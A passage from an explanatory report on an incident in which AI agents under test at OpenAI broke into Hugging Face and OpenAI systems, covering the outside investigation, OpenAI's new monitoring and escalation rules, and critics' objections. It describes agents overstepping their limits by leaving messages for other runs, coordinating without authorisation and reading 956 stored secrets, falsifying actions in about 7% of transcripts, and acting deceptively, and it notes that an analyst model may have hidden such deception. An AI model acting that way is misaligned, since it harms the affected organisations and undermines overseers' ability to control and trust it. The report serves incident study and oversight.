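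A shared record of open problems might have connected them. If the team in May had recorded there that agents were leaving messages for other runs in Artifactory, the responders could have found the entry on 5 July when they looked up the service that had failed. They would then have had a reason to keep the tests paused until they had dealt with the messages as well as the administrator access.

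### How outsiders reconstructed the events

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked mainly from two sets of records. The first was a copy of 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Most were file fragments, and the researchers reassembled the entries into about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

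The researchers matched messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, restoring links that the original records lacked. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To find out how much was missing, they looked for the action that had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that their data included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and a little over 90% of the activity itself.

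On the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the later visits, OpenAI supplied transcripts from nearly every agent that had used the main board, at the researchers' request. With this larger set, they could trace almost any message to its author and confirm that a name on the board usually belonged to one agent throughout, which they could not do before.

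Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could read them all in six days. The researchers had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

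GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and as an analyst it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The researchers did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had.

The records were not fully reliable either. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results that agents had falsified in small tests. Wijk and colleagues found only obvious cases and can't exclude subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different records, but neither resolves the difference.

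### What the investigation could not establish

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. The stoppage shrank the attack a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. It is unclear whether the agents would have achieved their aims if they had continued.

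OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first boards in May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The researchers agreed to seven questions about the agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well OpenAI investigated the incident.

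The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they mention it. They also acknowledge that, when drafting and editing, they considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

The findings about the agents are much better supported than anything known about the people involved. The public has only OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June and the decision on 27 June.

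### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced changes to both monitoring and escalation, but some of them were still in development when it published its reports.

| Weakness | Change announced | Status on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor read the agents' reasoning in these tests | Reasoning monitors for all training and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
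| Staff let the test continue after an alert | For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Expected of staff |
| Stopping the runs took hours | Tools to find and stop tests by workload, type of agent or task, and an automatic stop if nobody answers | In development |
| Teams did not connect their signals | Rules on what to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run | In development |
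| Agents found gaps in the controls | More sensors, decoys that raise an alarm, and regular automatic tests of the controls | In progress |

The 30-minute rule would probably have helped on 19 July. The first alert came at 12:03, and the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, at 14:43. A pause at 12:33 would have come about two hours before that, if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe and the tools to stop the runs had worked.

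It is less clear that the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June, because the staff established that the activity was real and judged that it could continue. The escalation rules matter more in such a case, because they are supposed to define which behaviour requires a response. OpenAI's list of examples includes unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, which would cover the message board. Whether the rules work will depend on thresholds that the company had not yet published, and on how many alerts the staff have to handle.

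### What critics said was missing

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" on 25 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that others in the industry could study them. The two accounts in August partly met this request.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI still left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. Companies can use ExploitGym's standard prompts or write their own, so outsiders can't tell how much the wording contributed. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap by reporting that the instructions made it clear that agents should use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Forlini also found OpenAI's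 technical report less detailed than the one Hugging Face had published in July, which included code and evidence from its systems.

Another critic, in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, notes that at least one model involved in the 19 July break-in belonged to the same class as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, and says this raises further questions. OpenAI describes the model in the break-in as separate from Astra but from the same family, with different training in the final stage.

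The main dispute is over how much OpenAI knew. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the company knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. One internal team did know, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whom that team told or whether anyone with the authority to stop the tests heard about it. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but wrote in the summary published the same day that they "should have".

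OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response, and state attorneys general may learn about those practices before the review is finished. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed the company and that other state attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents.
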